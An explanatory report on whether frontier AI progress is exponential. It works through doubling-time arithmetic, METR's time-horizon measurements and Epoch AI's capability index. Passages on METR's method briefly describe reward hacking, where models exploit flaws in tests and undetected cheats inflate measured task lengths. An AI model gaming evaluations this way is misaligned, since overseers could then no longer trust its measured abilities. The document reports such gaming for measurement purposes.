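# How fast frontier AI is advancing and how its risks are changing, as leading researchers judge it

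## What would it mean for AI progress to be exponential?

Frontier generative models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They produce text, computer code, images or sequences of actions in response to requests in ordinary language. In early December 2026, the leading public models come from three American companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed the same month with the models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google at first gave only selected cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), then opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days, with the model directing hundreds of other AI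 agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average since January.

Nobody seriously disputes that frontier AI systems are improving, but whether they are improving exponentially can only be answered for a specific measure of progress.

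### How developers build and test a model

Training begins with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text, code and images, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters whenever the network predicts the next piece of data badly. This stage, called pre-training, runs on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little ability to tell what a user wants.

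Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. When a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote, the model can make vast numbers of attempts without a person grading them. Post-training has contributed much to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

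A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is useful for only a limited time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits honest scores to near 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Newer benchmarks can saturate much faster. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 99.9% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments. The best other model in its table scored 30.2%.

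Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growth in compute the key to AI progress. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Linear and exponential growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, while linear growth adds the same amount, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Everyday usage is looser. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains the word as a number that "keeps going up faster", which would also fit the squares 1, 4, 9, 16. The squares increase by larger amounts each time but by smaller factors (4, then 2.25, then about 1.8), so their growth is not exponential.

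The formula for exponential growth is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time. With d in months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/d). A doubling time of seven months therefore means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and about 380 times in five years. Shorten it to five months and the five-year factor is 4,096. Modest disagreements about doubling times become enormous ones about the future.

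*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of where AI might go after it reaches human level, gives approximate yearly growth factors for the inputs to AI. The doubling times are calculated from these factors using the formula.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar of hardware | 1.5 | 20.5 months |
| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5 | 9.1 months |
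| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 | 6 months |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 7.6 months |
| "Effective compute" | 10 | 3.6 months |

Algorithmic efficiency here means that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. Effective compute combines the yearly gains from hardware (1.5×), spending (2.5×) and algorithms (3×). Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. The total is uncertain, since they also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which alone would double it.

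Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth flattens out, while growth faster than exponential bends upwards. The meaning of "linear" and "exponential" depends on whether the trend describes a quantity or its logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits curves to the logarithm of task length, so its "linear" trend is exponential growth in task length, and its "exponential" trend is an exponential of an exponential.

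### Faster than exponential, and S-shaped

In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose a quantity doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. If the pattern continues, the intervals add up to 24 months, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible in principle if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, though they expect physical and practical limits to slow the growth long before it reaches infinity.

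A curve that starts exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling is S-shaped, or sigmoid. In the simplest version, growth in each period is proportional to N × (1 − N/L), where L is the ceiling. While N is a small fraction of L the bracket is almost 1, and the equation is practically that of exponential growth. Here are both curves, starting from 1, with a ceiling of 1,000 for the S-curve:

| Doubling periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve |
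|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After six doublings the curves differ by 6%. Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task length ran from 5 to 66 hours. A ceiling of a million would have given nearly the same early numbers as a ceiling of a thousand, so the early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is.

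In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the task lengths of 15 leading models, which METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI, had read as exponential growth. The curve's inflection, the moment when growth stops speeding up, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap doesn't settle which shape is right, because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in raw task length, where the newest models dominate, while METR fitted logarithms, where missing by a factor of two counts equally for a task of seconds and a task of hours. Ge and colleagues say that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

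In their more interesting argument, AI progress comes from S-curves that multiply each other. Suppose that a model's ability is the product of its basic training and its skill at reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other drives growth, and the product keeps climbing steeply until the last technique in the series levels off. On this view, expecting AI progress to stay exponential means betting that researchers will keep finding new techniques.

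Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential ends but objects to confident predictions of when. The airspeed record stalled at around 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine. But official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and it did not. The next AI model released after the analysis by Ge and colleagues did not follow their curve either. The essay proposes a rule of thumb for someone with no understanding of the process, which is that a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting s more. By this rule, seven years of rapid scaling give a 22% chance of a break within two years. But the result depends on the starting date. If the trend is counted from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the chance is nearly a half.

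### Growth in what?

Most of the figures in the table of yearly factors are inputs, so they measure companies' effort rather than how much the models have improved.

Test scores are poorly suited to showing exponential growth, because a percentage cannot pass 100. On every benchmark that models eventually master, scores follow something like an S-curve, however the underlying ability changes. Composite indices avoid the ceiling for a while by changing their contents, but this makes scores from different versions harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Franzen reports that it scored 57 on version 5.0.

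The length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, has no such ceiling. Lee calculates that it rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a factor of 5,400. That factor measures growth in task length, not in capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and converts a seven-month doubling time into systems "over three times more capable each year", which would require a unit of capability.

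Price is a separate measure of progress, because it can fall sharply even when the best model doesn't improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how fast the cost of a given level of performance falls. They range from a factor of 3.23 a year on one mathematics test to a factor of 1,000 a year for token prices at some performance levels. Real-world effects may lag behind all of these measures. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

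Even measures of the same kind can show different trends. Epoch AI compared four capability measures from 2023 onwards and found that progress had sped up on three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. A single steady trend best fitted the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### Multiplied inputs, steady gains

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. Typically the error falls as a power of compute, E = a × C^(−b), so multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same proportion of the remaining error. If, hypothetically, ten times the compute cut the error by a tenth, then compute of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would give errors of 1.00, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Each step requires ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the error by slightly less.

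That is slow progress on the error scale, but the same series can be exponential on another scale. An agent that fails at 1% of its steps and cannot recover has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the length rises to about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, so an error rate that shrinks by a constant proportion each year produces task lengths that grow exponentially. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation is simplified, but it shows how "diminishing returns" and "exponential progress" can both describe the same models.

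Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponentially growing compute might yield linear gains in capability, exponential gains or something in between. They add that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but that simple versions have sometimes failed.

### Who does the judging

Independent evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run the same tests on rival companies' models and publish their methods. They can mostly test only models that companies have released or chosen to share, and good tests are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes a human, so Lee estimates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

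The laboratories see much more, including unreleased models, failed training runs and their own engineers' daily use of AI. They also choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported an ARC-AGI-3 result obtained with its own supporting software, which changed two settings. In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model, although its table shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 65.7.

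International panels bring together experts from many countries and disciplines, including people who disagree, so the points they agree on are informative. But the panels depend on published evidence, and their reports take months to draft, long enough for a new generation of models to appear.

Forecasters give probabilities and dates for specific events, so anyone can check their forecasts later. They mostly work from public information, and a forecast about "general AI" is only as clear as its definition of the term. Individual researchers can take an argument further than a committee would. Ge and colleagues did this from outside the industry, using public data on 15 models, while Genewein and most of his co-authors did it as employees of a company that builds such systems.

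## Is the length of task that AI can complete growing exponentially?

The length of software tasks that the best models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, at least for tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's measurements show no slowdown so far. The speed is less certain, with published doubling times ranging from about three months to about seven, depending mostly on which years the trend covers. Nearly all the evidence comes from METR, which introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025.

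A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. Agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR needs tasks of known length, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a collection that comes mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation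 and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. An ordinary average would give 2.3 hours, because the slowest person would count for more. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. METR adjusts this setup using a small, separate set of tasks, then runs every main task six times. Automatic searches and human reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the reviewers correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

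Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p for a task of any human length t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, while β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

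METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. They give a β of about 0.565, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
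|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Running an agent again on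 a task it has just failed therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

METR thinks its human task times probably overestimate how long an expert takes. Its contractors come to each task like a new hire or a freelancer, without knowing the project. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on tasks from the staff's ordinary work. A two-hour horizon can therefore correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's time.

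### The doubling times since March 2025

The first results covered models from GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025 and gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR later estimated the doubling time on those tasks at 196 days, or about six and a half months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table compares the doubling times from the two sets of tasks, with METR's 95% confidence intervals where it gave them. The yearly factors in the last column are calculated from the doubling times.

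| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both trends start from the same old estimates.

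Below that row, progress looks faster on the new tasks, although the two trends are based on mostly the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. These changes make the trend line steeper because they lower the early points and raise the late ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So a change of tasks can move the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

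Trends over short periods also depend on very few models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. He had thought models might reach eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5 managed little more than two hours. Within five months, METR's estimate of the doubling time from 2024 onwards, on the same original tasks, was 109 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates the new pace at tenfold growth a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and that once this training takes a sizeable share of their compute, it can no longer grow much faster than their total compute.

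METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. The new doubling time is being quoted as 3.6 months, a figure that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to the technology publication The Information. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

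A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. It lies between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it shows no further acceleration. Press accounts sometimes suggest acceleration by mixing up the periods. Newsroom America, for example, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to METR's trend since 2023, but METR announced seven months in March 2025.

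METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can handle 40-hour tasks, task length doubled about every four months between the two releases. But METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be about 2.4 months if the true figure were at the lower end, and task length would have shrunk if it were at the upper end. The comparison also covers only two models, tested on different sets of tasks, so it cannot establish a trend.

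### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR's original suite had 14 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. Version 1.1 had 31 such tasks, with measured times for only five. The expansion therefore added long tasks but made METR more dependent on estimates of how long they take humans.

It did narrow the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though the new interval still ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of its own tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample.

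Locating the 50% point on a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and there were fewer and fewer tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% where there is hardly any data. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had already corrected its fitting procedure in March.

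With so few long tasks, single results matter a great deal. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, and that one or two extra successes would raise a horizon significantly. Based on GPT-5's curve, solving 9 of the 14 instead of 7 would double a model's horizon if those tasks alone determined the curve. The other tasks in the suite reduce the effect, but two results still have a large influence. Most of the 14 were machine-learning problems or cybersecurity contests, and OpenAI had said it was training its Codex coding models in both skills. On this argument, part of the measured growth reflects training on similar tasks and will not carry over to other work.

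Reward hacking also inflates the measured time horizon, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR's reviewers look for cheats, and Time Horizon 1.1 dropped or changed some tasks because they were easy to exploit. Undetected cheats could distort the results most on long tasks, again because there are so few.

These problems affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

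If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. An error changes the slope only if it grows with task length, and even then its effect is limited. On the version 1.1 tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR estimates, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be about 18% longer, for example 155 days instead of 131.

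ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. If it did, the human completion times for those tasks would be misleadingly short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows.

### Is every doubling the same size?

On a chart of time horizons, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes counts the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI increases in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that could bend but never turn downwards, and used the same curve for all models.

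The fitted curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, the AI systems found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks about equally hard, although the longer tasks take a person 15 times as long. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, but a much bigger one to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

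To check that they were not just fitting noise, they sorted the tasks into 79 families, fitted the curves on four fifths of the families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both of their models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

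The finding is a problem for comparisons between the GPT-4 era and later years, but much less so for the recent trend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already had a horizon of an hour on the version 1.1 tasks, beyond the flat stretch, and the record horizons since then have been longer. A separate analysis in *BRIDGE* (2026) found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks, which supports the straight line as a general approximation but doesn't rule out a flat stretch in the middle. Neither analysis shows what happens beyond the longest existing tasks, which were about 30 hours long at the time of the October study. Nguyen and Fithian warn that newly built, longer tasks might follow a flatter or steeper curve, which would again change what a doubling means.

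They also calculated an ability score for each model that is not measured in human time, although human times helped estimate how hard each task is. After a simple rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task that models can complete.

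The trend's exponential shape depends on measuring progress in human time. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is proportional to the ability score α, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals corresponds to a score that rises by equal steps. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, one doubling of the horizon raises the chance of success on a given task from 50% to about 64%, and a second raises it to about 76%. Human time is still the more meaningful scale for anyone who wants to know how much work an agent can take on.

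The logistic curve is also a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a set of mathematical programming puzzles to compare it with a model in which every minute of human work carries the same chance of failure. The two methods ranked AI systems in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but they differ in how much the horizon shrinks when higher reliability is required. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes. METR's fit put it at 25 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for an AI, so it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

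### Why METR fits an exponential

METR estimates each model's time horizon from test results, without using the model's release date. It plots the horizons against time only afterwards, so it does not build growth into the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this point and do not dispute the exponential pattern.

METR tested three curves against the length of task that models released up to March 2025 could complete. An exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve cannot show where the ceiling is.

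The second reason is an argument against trying to predict a ceiling, but one could still be near. The first reason was harder to check during 2026. From May until the November update, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its chart might not have shown a slowdown or an acceleration among the newest models.

METR's comparison with the hyperbola also predates most of the recent data. On the version 1.1 tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2023 to 2024. Either faster-than-exponential growth or a single change of pace around 2024, with steady exponential growth before and after it, would produce this pattern. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slight evidence for a single change, because a doubling time that was still shrinking should by now be below 89 days. But the tasks changed in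 November, so that comparison is only approximate.

### What a month-long task would measure

All of this evidence concerns one kind of work. METR's follow-up studies found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

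Task length may also become less meaningful as tasks get longer. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this distinction becomes hard to maintain for long projects. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a month of software development into parts and work on them at the same time.

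Taken to the extreme, this would mean that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Horizons would then stop being informative, because longer tasks would not be much harder for the agents. Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will be this effective. Splitting a six-month project into parts that people can finish without understanding the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team of people would need, so that a long project that divides easily would rate as less difficult than one that doesn't.

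## What do combined benchmark scores show about the pace?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record in November 2026, scored well above even the faster trend. The ECI is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general capability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so it covers a wider range of tests than METR's time horizons. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that also covers unreleased models.

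### One scale for models that took different tests

Few models take all the same tests. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and on many new benchmarks the old models would score close to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. They used a formula similar to those of item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams:

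p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success or, for a whole benchmark, the expected score as a fraction. The model's ability is θ (its ECI score), and b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

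Suppose that tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 27% on X, a middle model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y, and a new model scores 73% on Y. With this slope, 73% puts a model 10 points above a test's difficulty and 27% puts it 10 points below. Each model is therefore 20 points above the one before it, so the new model is 40 points above the old one even though they never took the same test. The formula predicts that the new model would score about 95% on X.

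Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the test results.

The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 means nothing on its own, but the gap between two models can be compared with the gap between two others.

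A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

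### Why a straight line can mean exponential growth

Rearranged, the formula gives the logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

If ability rises by g points a year, then θ = θ0 + g × t after t years, and

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(a × g × t)

A steady rise in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^(a × g), every year. The factor depends on the benchmark's slope, a. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a coding test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. If ability rises 14 points a year, the odds grow each year by a factor of about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI.

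METR's formula has the same form, so each doubling of the time horizon also takes the same increase in ability. If each doubling takes the same number of ECI points, linear growth on the ECI means exponential growth in task length. In that case, people who call recent progress "linear" and people who call it "exponential" may be describing the same models.

The table uses a k of 5 points. Epoch AI put k at roughly 5 when it launched the index, and an earlier formula from Ho and colleagues gives about 4.5 on today's scale. They had fitted the formula on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest, where ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

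| ECI points per year | Doubling time of task length | Odds per year, slope 0.08 | Odds per year, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 months | × 1.6 | × 3.5 |
| 8.3 | 7.2 months | × 1.9 | × 5.7 |
| 14 | 4.3 months | × 3.1 | × 19 |
| 15.5 | 3.9 months | × 3.5 | × 26 |

A rate of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days for models released since 2023. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the value of k comes from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons. The index can show independently whether its own scores have started rising faster.

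### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the ECI record rose between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the record, trying thousands of dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, and the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The data favoured two lines over one by a factor of 5.7 on one standard comparison that penalises extra parameters. This is fair but not overwhelming evidence of a speed-up, since the fit used only 17 record-setting models.

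Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times in an earlier version of the data. When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

With data from September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and this gives the rates of 14 and 6 points a year. The published scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.64 on 12 September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 on 9 June 2026. That is a gain of 25.84 points in 635 days, or 1.74 years:

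25.84 / 1.74 = 14.9 points a year

Epoch AI's own line, fitted to all 13 record-setting reasoning models, rises 14.2 points a year. It is slightly flatter than a line from o1-mini to Fable 5 because o1-mini falls a little below it and Fable 5 a little above. For non-reasoning models, the same calculation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gives 5.8 points a year.

But that slower rate is largely due to one flat year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. The score then rose by 11 points in a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Measuring from the end of a plateau exaggerates the pace, and the plateau may be partly noise, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. Still, the 11-point rise suggests that some of the acceleration began before reasoning models arrived.

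The estimated date of the break supports this too, since its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. But a jump in scores that September could have pulled the estimate earlier. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the others, and the break is estimated with two lines that have to meet, which cannot represent such a jump. The reasoning-model labels don't settle the cause either, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, and companies were increasing reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions at about the same time.

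### Eight curves tested on later results

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI asked whether the acceleration also appeared outside the ECI, and what shape it had. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests, from school competitions to the research-level problems of FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

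| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = A + Bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change |
| Broken line | One line, with at most one break | Changes at most once |
| Line with a logarithm | y = A + t(B + C ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = A + Bt + Ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
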